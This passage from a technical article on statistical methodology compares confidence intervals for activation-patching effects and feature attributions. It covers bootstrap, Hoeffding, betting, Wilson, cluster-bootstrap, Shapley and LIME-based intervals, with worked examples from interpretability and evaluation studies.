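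The BCa bootstrap (bias-corrected and accelerated) uses different percentiles if the scores are skewed. Let z₀ be the normal quantile of the share of bootstrap averages below the observed average. Let a be the acceleration, which for a mean is roughly the skewness of the scores divided by 6√n. The lower limit is then the percentile at

Φ(z₀ + (z₀ − 1.96)/(1 − a(z₀ − 1.96))),

where Φ is the normal distribution function, and the upper limit has +1.96 in place of −1.96. With a skewness of 2 and 100 scores, z₀ and a are both about 0.033. The limits move to the 3.8th and 98.5th percentiles, which shifts the interval towards the long tail.

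Both bootstraps need independent scores with a finite variance (BCa's correction also needs a finite third moment), and their guarantees are asymptotic. Like the normal interval, both bootstrap intervals shrink to the single point 0 if all sampled scores are zero, because resampling cannot produce a score that was not in the sample.

### Intervals from known limits

If every score must lie between a and b, Hoeffding's interval has at least 95% coverage at every sample size. Its half-width is

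(b − a) × √(ln(2/α)/(2n)).

With limits of −1 and 1 and α = 0.05, the half-width of the Hoeffding interval is 0.272 for 100 pairs and 0.086 for 1,000. The formula doesn't contain the standard deviation, so the interval has to be wide enough for the most variable distribution within the limits, in which every score is either −1 or 1. It can therefore be far wider than necessary for less variable data, as *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* points out.

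An older inequality, Bennett's, gives a narrower interval when the true variance is small and known. Simply inserting the sample variance instead would not always be valid, because a sample that misses the rare large scores also understates the variance. The empirical Bernstein interval adds a second term to compensate:

s × √(2 ln(4/α)/n) + 7(b − a) ln(4/α)/(3(n − 1)), where s is the standard deviation of the scores.

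With 100 pairs the two terms are 0.074 and 0.207, so the half-width is 0.281, slightly wider than Hoeffding's. The second term shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, so with 1,000 pairs the half-width is 0.023 + 0.020, or about 0.044. In this example the empirical Bernstein interval becomes narrower than Hoeffding's at about 110 pairs.

The Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein intervals both assume independent draws and known limits, and their guarantees hold in finite samples. However, they can be much wider than the normal interval. In the earlier example, 400 scores had an average of −0.080, a standard deviation of 0.10, and limits of −2 and 2. The normal interval ran from −0.090 to −0.070. Hoeffding's runs from about −0.35 to 0.19 and the empirical Bernstein interval from −0.20 to 0.04, so neither excludes zero. Excluding zero would take about 600 pairs with empirical Bernstein and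 4,600 with Hoeffding.

*Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) describes a better finite-sample interval, by Romano and Wolf, for scores with known bounds. It is conservative at every sample size but asymptotically efficient, so in large samples it is almost no wider than necessary.

### Stopping early

Suppose someone computes a normal 95% interval after every 100 pairs, up to 1,000, and stops as soon as one excludes zero, instead of choosing n in advance. If the connection has no effect and the scores are normally distributed, at least one of the ten intervals excludes zero about 19% of the time.

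One remedy is to divide the permitted 5% equally among the ten looks. Hoeffding's formula with α = 0.005 then gives half-widths of 0.35 at 100 pairs and 0.11 at 1,000, and the probability that any of the ten intervals misses the true effect is at most 5%. The researcher can also allow a look after every pair, with no upper limit on n, by allotting 0.05/(n(n + 1)) to the nth look, because these amounts add up to 0.05. The resulting intervals form a simple confidence sequence, with half-widths of 0.51 at 100 pairs and 0.19 at 1,000.

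Betting produces much narrower sequences. To test a candidate mean c, a hypothetical gambler starts with one unit of capital, puts half on scores above c and half on scores below c, and never moves money between the two halves. After each score X, the first half is multiplied by 1 + λ(X − c) and the second by 1 − λ(X − c), where λ is the size of the bet. If c is the true mean, both bets are fair, and Ville's inequality limits the probability that the total ever reaches 20 units to 1/20. The candidates for which the total has never reached 20 units form a 95% confidence sequence, obtained by inverting tests as for an ordinary confidence set.

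Suppose half of the 100 scores are 0.25 and half are 0.75, and λ = 0.5, which can never bankrupt the gambler. Against c = 0.40, the bet on higher scores starts with half a unit, which is multiplied by 1.175 for each score of 0.75 and by 0.925 for each score of 0.25. After 100 scores it has grown to about 32 units, so the set excludes 0.40. The set contains the values from about 0.41 to 0.59, a half-width of 0.090. At 1,000 scores the half-width is 0.023. If λ stayed fixed, the bet would eventually be too large and the half-width would never fall below about 0.016, so practical methods reduce λ as data accumulate.

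| Interval | Needed besides independent draws | Guarantee | Half-width, 100 pairs | Half-width, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Finite variance | Asymptotic | 0.049 | 0.0155 |
| Student's t | Finite variance | Asymptotic; exact for normal scores | 0.050 | 0.0155 |
| Percentile or BCa bootstrap | Finite variance (BCa: third moment) | Asymptotic | about 0.049 | about 0.0155 |
| Hoeffding | Known limits | Finite-sample | 0.272 | 0.086 |
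| Empirical Bernstein | Known limits | Finite-sample | 0.281 | 0.044 |
| Hoeffding, a look after every pair | Known limits | Finite-sample, at all n at once | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Betting with λ = 0.5 (scores of 0.25 and 0.75) | Known limits | Finite-sample, at all n at once | 0.090 | 0.023 |

### Yes/no outcomes

Sometimes the parameter is the proportion of pairs on which patching the connection changes the network's most probable continuation from a number above 32 to one below it. If this happens on 10 of 100 pairs, the normal interval runs from 4.1% to 15.9%. If it happens on none, the interval is again the single point 0.

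The Wilson interval is found by testing each candidate proportion p with the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n), which is computed from p instead of estimated from the data. The interval runs from 5.5% to 17.4% for 10 changes in 100, and from 0 to 3.7% for no changes in 100. Its guarantee is still asymptotic, because the test uses a normal approximation.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. For ten observed changes, it contains every p for which the probability of ten or more changes and the probability of ten or fewer are both at least 2.5%. This interval runs from 4.9% to 17.6%. For no observed changes, the interval runs from 0 to 3.6%. Coverage is at least 95% at every n, and often higher. Both intervals require independent draws with the same probability of a change.

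Wilson intervals are usually shorter, but they can contain the true proportion too rarely when effects are rare. A single change in 100 pairs gives a lower Wilson limit of 0.18%. If the true proportion is 0.17%, the interval therefore contains it only when no change occurs, which has a probability of 84%.

### Effects without known limits

Researchers often measure patching effects on logits, the scores a network converts into probabilities. Méloux and colleagues, for example, used a difference in probabilities for the Greater-Than task but a difference in logits for a task about indirect objects. Logit differences have no obvious upper limit, so they are subject to the impossibility theorem from Bahadur and Savage's *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (1956).

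*Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) gives a short proof. Suppose a score is 0 with probability 0.9931 and some other number u with probability 0.0069. About half of all samples of 100 scores will then contain only zeros. A 95% procedure may miss the mean in at most 5% of samples, so when it sees 100 zeros, its interval must contain the mean with a probability of at least 90%. But the mean is 0.0069u, and u can be any number. If u is 145, the mean is about 1, and if u is 145,000, the mean is about 1,000. The sample of zeros is the same in both cases, so the interval must allow for every possible mean, which makes it the whole number line unless the procedure adds randomness of its own.

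The same problem can arise when the sample is not all zeros, because any distribution can be changed to include an extreme value so rare that the sample will probably miss it. A larger sample does not solve the problem, because the extreme value can be made even rarer.

For logit differences, a researcher has several ways out, each at a price:

- **Find a limit.** GPT-2 small rescales its last activations before it computes the logits, so a bound on the logits does exist. It may be too loose to be useful. If it only confined the scores to the range from −100 to 100 (invented figures), Hoeffding's half-width for 1,000 pairs would be 8.6.
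- **Change the measure.** A difference in probabilities has natural limits, and a researcher can also clip large logit differences. In both cases the parameter is a different one.
- **Assume limited tails.** With the limit on kurtosis that Derumigny and colleagues assume, an interval for a mean can be valid at every n and also tend to exact coverage. The sample alone cannot establish that limit.
- **Use the median.** For 100 scores from a continuous distribution, the interval from the 40th smallest to the 61st smallest contains the median with a probability of 96%, without any assumption about tails. But a connection that matters on one prompt in five has a median effect of zero.

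A weaker restriction can give a lower limit. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* constructs tests that assume only that the data are never negative, as with the absolute size of a logit change. An upper limit remains impossible because u in the proof can be positive, but a lower limit may be enough to show that a connection matters.

The normal interval can still be useful for logits, but the theorem implies that a small-sample claim about a mean logit difference depends on an assumption about rare prompts, even if that assumption does not appear in the formula.

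### Coverage in simulations

Most intervals in common use have only asymptotic guarantees, so their coverage in small samples has to be estimated by simulation. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*. They took the real results of 19 models on each of 24 tasks, fitted a smooth distribution to each set of results, and treated that distribution as the truth. They then drew 10,000 samples at each of several sizes from every distribution and counted how often the intervals contained the true value.

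The image segmentation results resemble patching scores, since each image gets one number and the parameter is the mean. For a score that measures the overlap between a model's outline of an organ and an expert's, the t interval's coverage with ten images was 92.5%, and the bootstraps' was 88% to 89%. By about 50 images, BCa matched the t interval and the percentile bootstrap's coverage was slightly lower. BCa performed badly for medians, where its coverage fell as the sample grew, so it is a poor choice for the median of patching scores.

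Skewed scores needed more data. The overlap score typically needed about 25 images to reach 92.5% coverage, while a score based on the average distance between the two outlines needed about 75. On a quarter of the model and task combinations, the distance score needed about 125. Skewness accounted for about 48% of the variation in how quickly coverage improved. A connection that matters a lot on a few prompts and little on the others also has skewed scores, so the larger sample sizes are probably the better guide.

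Hoeffding's interval was typically more than three times as wide as the t interval. The empirical Bernstein interval was narrower than Hoeffding's only with about 200 images or more, and in the limit it was still 1.51 times as wide as the t interval. The formulas above give the same ratio, √(2 ln 80)/1.96. André and colleagues present the extra width as necessary for a finite-sample guarantee. However, they tested only these two finite-sample methods for means, and the betting example shows that the extra width can be much smaller.

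The simulations also cannot show how well an interval handles rare events absent from the original data. A distribution fitted to a few hundred results has almost no probability far from those results, so an interval can do well in the simulation and still fail for an effect that appears on one prompt in a thousand.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to using the normal interval for yes/no outcomes on language-model benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. They drew a model's true accuracy uniformly between 0 and 1, simulated its answers, and computed intervals for data sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals covered the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also covered it less often than they should, and Clopper–Pearson intervals were too wide. Wilson intervals and Bayesian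 credible intervals with a uniform prior did well.

André and colleagues found the same ranking of methods for the accuracy of image classifiers. With ten images, the median coverage of Wilson intervals was close to 95%, compared with 91% for the percentile bootstrap and 88% for BCa. The difference mattered in practice only below about 25 images.

The normal interval's coverage of 92.5%, instead of the intended 95%, is an average over all accuracies. Coverage is far worse when the true proportion is close to 0 or 1, and effects of single connections are often rare enough for the proportion to be near 0. Bowyer and colleagues generated the accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian intervals use as a prior, which favours those intervals. When they repeated the simulations with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal ones. They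 accept that the normal interval works with thousands of independent questions and deliberately name no exact threshold. For a yes/no patching effect, the Wilson interval takes no extra effort, so there is little reason to use the normal one.

### Prompts that share a source

The constructions so far treat the scores as independent, but researchers often generate hundreds of prompts from a few sentence templates. Scores from one template tend to resemble each other, so they contain less information than the same number of independent scores.

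Let ρ be the share of the variance that lies between templates. With m prompts from each template, the variance of the average is larger than for independent prompts by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

which survey statisticians call the design effect. Suppose the 100 pairs in the example come from ten templates and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 3.7, so the half-width should be 0.094 instead of 0.049. Adding prompts to the same ten templates soon stops helping, because the differences between templates remain.

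*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on real benchmark results. In a set of school mathematics problems, templates accounted for about three quarters of the variance in a small model's success. Drawing 100 problems from 10 templates instead of 100 templates raised the standard deviation of the score from 2.7 to 9.2 percentage points. Intervals that assumed independence kept almost the same width, and their coverage fell from 99% to 51%. In a set of programming tasks, the software project behind a task typically explained only about 3% of the variance, so no single correction works for every benchmark.

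The usual remedy is a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole templates with all their prompts instead of single prompts. It needs enough templates to show how much they differ. In Qiu's experiments, nominal 95% cluster bootstrap intervals had these coverages:

| Sources in the sample | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 50 templates | 97% |
| 20 templates | 93% |
| 10 templates | 85% |
| 8 software projects | 91% |
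| 4 software projects | 82% |
| 2 software projects | 53% |
| 1 software project | 0% |

The ten templates were spread over three levels of difficulty, so each level had only three or four. For the software projects, part of the failure came from bias, because the sampling gave small projects too much weight.

Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that clustered standard errors, the formula-based version of the same remedy, also fail in small samples. Only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage at every size they tried. Qiu instead estimates ρ from earlier results and widens the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect, which brought coverage for average success rates to 93–98%. For patching, ρ could be estimated from earlier runs on the same task. But ρ depends on both the model and the task, and Qiu did not show that an estimate from one model is valid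 for another.

### Choosing the unit of resampling

The right unit to resample depends on what the parameter averages over. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, asked language models how strongly they agreed with political statements. They sampled 30 answers to each prompt, converted them to a scale from −1 to 1, and bootstrapped the 30 answers. This gives an interval for the model's mean answer to that prompt, which they needed to decide whether the model clearly leaned one way.

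The interval for a single prompt would be the wrong one for a claim about political statements in general. For one of the models, repeated answers to the same prompt typically differed by less than half a point on the original seven-point scale, while the average answers to different statements differed by more than two points. A researcher with access to the network can also partly avoid the need for the single-prompt interval by computing the mean answer from the probabilities of the seven options.

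Two choices of unit can give very different intervals for the same number. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added a vector that represents a concept to a model's activations at one of ten positions in a prompt, then asked the model which position they had changed. They had identified some attention heads that influence whether the model reports a change ("gate heads") and others that influence which position it names ("router heads"). In one experiment, they set the gate heads' outputs to their values from a run with one position changed, and the router heads' outputs to their values from a run with a different position changed. Gemma-3-12B then named the position from the router heads' run in 40.1% of trials.

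A Wilson interval over the 1.62 million trials runs from 40.0% to 40.1%. A bootstrap that resamples the ten positions the gate heads' outputs came from, keeping each position's trials together, gives 31.0% to 47.4%, about as wide as an interval from 140 independent trials. Zou and colleagues report both, and explain that the Wilson intervals describe sampling over trials, not variation between the ways of labelling the positions.

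The wider interval is appropriate for a claim about positions in longer prompts, because the differences between these ten positions are then sampling error, and ten is a small sample. If the claim covers only these ten positions, the differences are not sampling error and the narrower interval is appropriate. Neither interval allows for new kinds of label, although the rate ranged from 15% with shuffled number words to 63% with ordered digits, the labels Zou and colleagues had used to select the heads.

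Without an added vector, the model's answer depends only on the prompt, so repeating the prompt for each concept and position only produces copies of the same answer. Zou and colleagues therefore based the intervals for this case on 180 prompts instead of 180,000 trials.

### What five prompt pairs can support

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied how language models prepare a rhyme for the second line of a couplet. They used five pairs of prompts whose first lines end in words with similar meanings but different rhymes, such as "fright" and "fear". For each pair, they copied the activation at one position from the run on the second prompt into the run on the first, sampled 20 completions, and counted how often the model's next line rhymed with the second prompt's word.

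In Qwen3-4B, patching the last word of the line at the most effective layer redirected the rhyme in 48% of completions. Ma and Rui treated the prompt pair as the independent unit, and their cluster bootstrap gave an interval from 25% to 72%. A Wilson interval for 48 successes in 100 independent trials would run only from 38% to 58%. The difference in width implies a design effect of almost six, so the 100 completions carry about as much information as 17 independent ones. In another table, where they patched all layers at once, Ma and Rui used Wilson intervals on the pooled 100 completions. Those intervals are narrower because they ignore the differences between pairs, so they don't support a claim about new pairs.

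Even the wider interval is probably too narrow. With five clusters, the bootstrap understates the standard error by about 11%, and its percentiles correspond to a multiplier near 1.96, while the t distribution for five observations requires 2.78. If the five success rates were draws from a normal distribution, a nominal 95% interval of this kind would cover the mean about 85% of the time, which agrees with Qiu's results for four and eight software projects. Correcting the standard error and the multiplier widens the interval to roughly 0.11 to 0.85. Choosing the most effective layer also biases the estimated effect upward, as happens whenever someone reports the largest of many effects.

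The study's main result is better supported. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break redirected the rhyme in 63% of completions, with an interval of 48% to 78%. The same rough correction widens the interval to between 39% and 87%. The success rate was between 40% and 90% in all five pairs. An effect this large is hard to attribute to chance, and Ma and Rui found the same pattern with a different intervention and many more prompts.

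Five successes out of five leave much uncertainty about how common the effect is. The Clopper–Pearson interval for the proportion of such pairs in which it occurs starts at 48%, so the effect could be absent from about half of them. In two smaller Gemma models, patching the line break had no effect on any of the five pairs, and the bootstrap interval was the single point 0. The Clopper–Pearson interval would allow an effect in up to 52% of pairs. Both Clopper–Pearson intervals assume that the five pairs are random draws from some population of couplets, which Ma and Rui do not define.

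More completions for the same five pairs would hardly narrow the interval. If the pairs differ as much as the design effect implies, spreading the same 100 completions over 50 pairs, two for each, would cut the width by about half.

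## Intervals for feature attributions

For a fixed network and a fixed input, a feature attribution has an exact value, but computing it usually takes too many runs of the network. Analysts therefore estimate it from a random sample of runs. They can reduce the sampling error to almost any level by adding runs, as far as their computing budget allows. They can't do this when they have only old records of the network's outputs, or when they want to know how much a feature matters in a whole population.

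### What a Shapley value averages over

As a formula, the Shapley value of feature i for an input x is

φᵢ = E[v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)],

where P is the set of features that come before i in a random order, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known, minus its output when none are. With 20 features there are about a million sets S, so analysts usually average over a random sample of orders.

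Sampling is used a second time to fill in values for the unknown features. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) take these values from a reference input r, such as another record in the data. They usually want an average over a distribution of references, which they estimate from a sample.

One of their examples is a model that recommends applicants to a moving company only if they are both male and good lifters. The applicant to explain is both. The attributions depend on the reference:

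| Reference | Share of applicants | Attribution to "male" | Attribution to "good lifter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither male nor a good lifter | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Male, not a good lifter | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 50% | 0 | 0 |

When the baseline is someone who is neither male nor a good lifter, each feature gets half the credit, because the recommendation appears only once both features are added, and each is added second in half the orders. Weighting the rows by their shares gives Shapley values of 0.05 for "male" and 0.45 for "good lifter".

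### One interval for orders and references

The weighting in this example works in general. Shapley values are linear in v, so the Shapley value for a distribution of references is the average of the values for single references:

φᵢ = E[φᵢ(R)], with R drawn from the reference distribution.

An analyst can therefore draw N references, compute the Shapley value against each one, and treat the N results as an ordinary sample. If exact computation takes too long, a random sample of feature orders gives an unbiased estimate for each reference. These estimates still have mean φᵢ over orders and references, so Merrick and Taly apply the normal interval to them. The standard deviation of the N estimates includes the variation from both sources, so the interval needs no separate term for the orders.

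The N estimates must be independent, so the analyst must draw new orders for each reference. In the hiring example, if the analyst used the same order for every reference, the average for "male" would converge to either 0 or 0.1, depending on the order, rather than to 0.05, and the interval would shrink around that wrong value.

Let V be the variance of the exact values across references, and U the variance across orders for a given reference, averaged over references. With k orders for each of N references, the variance of the average is (V + U/k)/N. For "male", V is 0.0225 and U is 0.025. A hundred references with one order each give a standard error of 0.022. Ten references with ten orders each take about as many model runs but give a standard error of 0.050, so it is better to use the runs on new references than on more orders for the same ones. An analyst who has used ten orders per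 reference should average the ten changes for each reference before computing the interval, because treating all hundred changes as independent would make the interval less than half as wide as it should be.

Merrick and Taly explained one model's prediction that people would rent 210 bicycles in a particular hour. With 100 references, the 95% interval for the attribution to the hour of the day ran from −36 to 15 rentals, and the interval for whether it was a working day ran from −1 to 12. Using the whole test set as references narrowed the first interval to 0.0 to 5.1 and the second to 0.6 to 2.0. At the time, the official software for KernelSHAP, a popular way to estimate Shapley values, displayed a warning if a user supplied more than 100 references.

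The narrow interval for the hour could still mislead a reader. The hour's mean attribution was only about 3 rentals because large positive and negative values cancelled out, but in over 60% of the comparisons with single references, the hour had the largest attribution of all five features.

The interval's guarantee is asymptotic, but if the output is a probability, every single-reference value lies between −1 and 1, so the finite-sample intervals and confidence sequences for bounded scores also apply. None of these methods works for the observational Shapley value, which draws the unknown features from their distribution given the known ones. The distribution of references then changes with S, so the value is no longer an average of single-reference values.

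### Perturbations and the local linear fit

LIME explains a prediction by fitting a linear model to the network's behaviour around one input. It switches features off at random (for an image, by blacking out patches), runs the network on each perturbed input z, and chooses the coefficients φ that minimise

Σ π(z) (f(z) − φ·z)²,

where the weight π(z) is larger for perturbations closer to the original input. The coefficients are the attributions. KernelSHAP solves the same regression with weights that make the coefficients equal to the Shapley values. In both cases, the explanation parameter is the set of coefficients that infinitely many perturbations would give.

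Unlike most regressions, this one has no noise in its data, because f(z) is exactly what the network returns. If the network were linear in the switched features, a few perturbations would determine the coefficients. Sampling error arises because the network is not linear, so the best linear fit depends on which perturbations the analyst drew.

The error also varies widely between inputs. Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, ran LIME repeatedly with the same settings. The order of the features hardly changed between runs for about 69% of inputs in a set of diabetes records, but for only about 28% in larger synthetic data. They also found almost no correlation between the size of an attribution and its variability, so analysts cannot assume that large attributions are more precise.

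Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, obtain intervals by treating the regression as a Bayesian model. They assume that

f(z) = φ·z + ε, where ε is normal with mean 0 and variance σ²/π(z),

and put a normal prior centred on zero on the coefficients and a nearly uninformative prior on σ². The posterior then has a closed form. Its mean is the ordinary LIME or KernelSHAP answer, and its spread gives a credible interval for each coefficient at almost no extra cost. They call the two versions BayesLIME and BayesSHAP.

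The same model predicts how many perturbations an analyst will need. If each feature is present in half of the perturbations, the variance of a coefficient after N perturbations is about 4s²/(π̄N), where s² is the weighted average squared error of the fit and π̄ is the average weight. The analyst runs a small first batch of S perturbations to estimate s², then solves for N. For a 95% interval with half-width W, the number still to run is

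G = 4s²/(π̄ × (W/1.96)²) − S.

The paper calls W the width, but its derivation makes it the half-width. As an invented example, suppose a first batch of 200 perturbations gives s² = 0.05 and π̄ = 0.5. A half-width of 0.05 then takes about 415 perturbations beyond the first batch, and a half-width of 0.025 takes about 2,260. On 100 images of the handwritten digit 4, the intervals came out about as wide as requested. The number of perturbations required ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the lowest level of certainty, and up to 20,000 at higher levels, so a fixed default would waste runs on some images and be far too small for others.

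To check coverage, Slack and colleagues computed 95% intervals from 100 perturbations and counted how often they contained the coefficients from a fit to 10,000 perturbations. Across two tabular datasets and several kinds of image, coverage ranged from 91.4% to 97.2% for BayesLIME and from 87.9% to 98.4% for BayesSHAP. That is good for such a small sample, but these experiments don't guarantee coverage in general. The model treats ε as random noise whose variance depends on the weights, but the errors are actually systematic differences between a curved function and a line. Robust standard errors, which statisticians use when a regression model may be wrong, would rely less on this assumption.

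As the number of perturbations grows, the intervals for the LIME coefficients shrink toward zero width, but the estimated size of ε converges to the error of the linear fit. A coefficient can therefore be estimated very precisely even when the linear model approximates the network poorly.

Slack and colleagues also propose choosing perturbations where the fit is most uncertain. On photographs of French bulldogs, the quality of the fit stabilised within a couple of hundred model runs, compared with more than 1,000 for random perturbations. For a nonlinear network, choosing perturbations this way could change the linear fit that the regression converges to, although they found no such bias in their tests.

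### When the network cannot be queried

An outside auditor may have only a log of inputs and outputs, because of privacy rules or the cost of running the model. Ahn, Grana and colleagues estimate attributions from such a log in *Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access* (2023). The attribution they estimate is the slope of the network's output with respect to one feature at the input of interest or, for a categorical feature, the change in the output from a baseline category.

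One paper fits a polynomial to the m records closest to the input and uses the polynomial's slope as the estimate. To get the interval, it refits the polynomial on about 1,000 random subsets, each containing a share c of the m records, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the slopes. It calls this a bootstrap, although an ordinary bootstrap draws as many records as the original sample, with replacement.

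Ahn and colleagues tested the method on an irregular function with two continuous and two categorical features and known true attributions. In one example with 2,000 records, the 95% intervals from regression theory missed the true attributions for three of the four features, while the subset intervals contained all four. Wider regression intervals could have contained them too, so the researchers also varied the settings and compared average width with coverage for one feature. The subset and regression intervals needed the same width to reach coverage of up to about 80%. Beyond that, widening the regression intervals added little coverage, while the coverage of the subset intervals kept rising. BayesLIME, adapted to use the same records and fit polynomials, also did not exceed 80% coverage unless its intervals were impractically wide.

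The comparison shows that formulas which treat misfit as noise can fall well short of 95% coverage here. It does not establish a confidence level for the subset intervals, which Ahn and colleagues decline to call confidence intervals. The width of these intervals depends heavily on c. For a simple average, the spread between subsets equals the true sampling error multiplied by √((1 − c)/c). This factor is 1 when c is 0.5 and a third when c is 0.9, the value Ahn and colleagues used for a credit model and a spam filter. If slopes behave similarly, the intervals for those two models were much too narrow to represent sampling error. Standard subsampling methods correct for this factor.

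A larger neighbourhood also narrows the interval, partly by averaging more records and partly by making the polynomial too flat. The reported uncertainty can therefore fall while the bias grows. Without access to the network, the auditor cannot check which effect narrowed the interval, and running more subsets doesn't help because the records stay the same.

### Average importance in a population

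To find out which features matter overall, analysts usually average the absolute or squared Shapley values over many inputs. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, construct confidence intervals for

θₚ = E|φ(X)|ᵖ,

the population mean of the p-th power of the absolute Shapley value. The mean absolute value has p = 1 and the mean square p = 2. Their φ(x) is not the Shapley value of any particular network. It comes from the true regression function μ(x), the average outcome among people or things with features x, which the analyst has to estimate from data. (The conformal intervals of Watson and colleagues had a different target again, the Shapley value of the next record.)

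The obvious way to form the estimate is to fit a model of φ, compute its values on new records, and average their p-th powers. Error in the fitted model carries over into the average, so the usual interval is valid only if that error shrinks faster than 1/√n, which is generally impossible.

Their remedy subtracts the main part of this error. Suppose the true value for some record is 0.5 and the model gives 0.6. The square should be 0.25, but squaring the model's value gives 0.36. The correction adds the slope of the square, 2 × 0.6, times the true value minus the model's value, −0.1. The result is 0.24. This reduces the error from 0.11 to 0.01, which is the square of the model's error.

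In practice nobody knows the true value of 0.5, but a second record can stand in for it. Let (X, Y) and (X′, Y′) be two records of features and outcomes. The corrected score for the pair is

|φ̂(X)|ᵖ + γ̂(X)(ψ(X, X′) − φ̂(X)) + α̂(X′)(Y′ − μ̂(X′)).

Here ψ(X, X′) is the single-reference Shapley value that Merrick and Taly average, computed from the fitted regression μ̂ with input X and reference X′. The factor γ̂ estimates the slope of the p-th power. The last term uses the real outcomes to correct errors in μ̂, with weights α̂ that depend on how the features vary together. The estimate of θₚ is the average of the score over all pairs of records, with each record serving as both input and reference. The interval is this estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

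For p ≥ 2, the main conditions for its asymptotic validity are:

- The records are independent draws and the outcomes are bounded.
- Mixtures of two records are plausible as records. Age and years of work experience can violate this, because one person's age of 20 combined with another's 30 years of experience describes nobody.
- The analyst fits φ̂, μ̂, γ̂ and α̂ on separate data. The error of φ̂ shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), and the products of certain pairs of errors shrink faster than n^(−1/2).
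- The score varies in the population, so that its standard error is not zero in the limit.

The mean absolute value, which people use most, is harder because |φ| has no slope at zero. Whitehouse and colleagues replace |φ| with the smooth function |φ| × tanh(β|φ|). With β = 100, a value of 0.05 hardly changes, but 0.005 becomes about 0.0023. The smoothing causes difficulty by shrinking values close to zero, though it leaves values of exactly zero unchanged.

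A larger β reduces this bias but makes the estimate more sensitive to errors in φ̂. If the density of |φ| near zero is bounded, β has to grow faster than n^(1/4), and the error of φ̂ has to shrink faster than about n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/4). The more the values of |φ| concentrate near zero, the closer this required rate comes to n^(−1/2), which is unattainable. The right β depends on this concentration, which an analyst doesn't know in advance because φ is unknown.

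Another problem is that the normal approximation fails for a feature with no effect, because its Shapley values are all zero and the standard error tends to zero. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest never letting the variance in the formula fall below some constant c. (Their printed formula takes the smaller of the variance and c, but their explanation requires the larger.) This keeps the interval valid, with coverage that tends to 100%, but the width for irrelevant features depends on an arbitrary choice of c.

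An auditor who cares about one fixed network f can use the same formula with Y = f(X). The regression function is then the network itself, so the last term of the score disappears, and more model runs can improve φ̂. The remaining error comes mostly from the limited number of inputs. The theorem is still asymptotic and doesn't give a sample size at which coverage is close to 95%.

### Finite-sample bounds for sparse explanations

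Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) give a finite-sample guarantee for the error of an explanation, but not for its coefficients. Their explanations are linear, use at most k features, and must reproduce the network's output exactly at the input x. In one of their examples, a customer's loan rate of 8% is the sum of −3 points for a low debt ratio and +11 for a short credit history.

The aim is to limit the relevance error, which for a classifier is the probability that an input the explanation does not distinguish from x gets a different label. The inputs come from a neighbourhood of x in which each feature is binary and keeps its value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), so a larger σ means a tighter neighbourhood.

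Finding the explanation with the lowest relevance error is intractable for neural networks, so the method instead minimises the fidelity error, a quarter of the average squared difference between the explanation's output and the network's. With k features, the relevance error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ times the fidelity error. For five features, this factor is 4.8 at σ = 1 and 1.3 at σ = 3.

The sampling guarantee covers all admissible explanations at once. With d features in total and coefficients between −1 and 1, suppose the number of sampled inputs m is at least

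(k + 1)⁴/(4ε²) × (16 ln(2d) + ln(2/δ)).

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every admissible explanation has a relevance error of at most (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ times its measured fidelity error plus ε. Because the bound holds for all admissible explanations simultaneously, it remains valid when an analyst uses the same sample to search for the best one.

For k = 5, d = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires a very large sample of about 2.9 million network runs. Koriche and colleagues describe the constants as "quite conservative" and use 5,000 samples in their main comparison. With that many samples, the formula gives an ε of about 2.4, but the relevance error cannot exceed 1. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for those explanations, however well they perform in the experiments.

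Using a second sample would take far less computation. After choosing an explanation, the analyst can draw new inputs from the neighbourhood, keep those that are indistinguishable from x under the explanation, and run the network only on them. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 150 such runs bound the relevance error to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. This check certifies only the chosen explanation, but that is usually the only one people read.

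The bound also does not determine the coefficients. Two explanations with different features can both have a low error, so a low error is not evidence that the true weight of the debt ratio is close to −3 points.

### What each interval holds fixed

| Method | What varies between samples | What stays fixed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders and references | Orders, reference inputs | Network, input, reference distribution | Asymptotic |
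| BayesLIME and BayesSHAP | Perturbations | Network, input, perturbation method and weights | Bayesian, under the noise model |
| Subsets of recorded queries | Records near the input | Network, input, neighbourhood size, polynomial degree | None stated |
| Mean power of the Shapley value | Inputs and outcomes | Population, which also supplies the references | Asymptotic |
| Sparse linear explanations | Perturbed inputs | Network, input, neighbourhood | Finite-sample, for the error only |

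An interval computed for a fixed network does not include the variation from retraining that Hwang and colleagues measured. If the input is fixed, the interval applies only to that applicant or image, so even a very similar applicant needs a new calculation.

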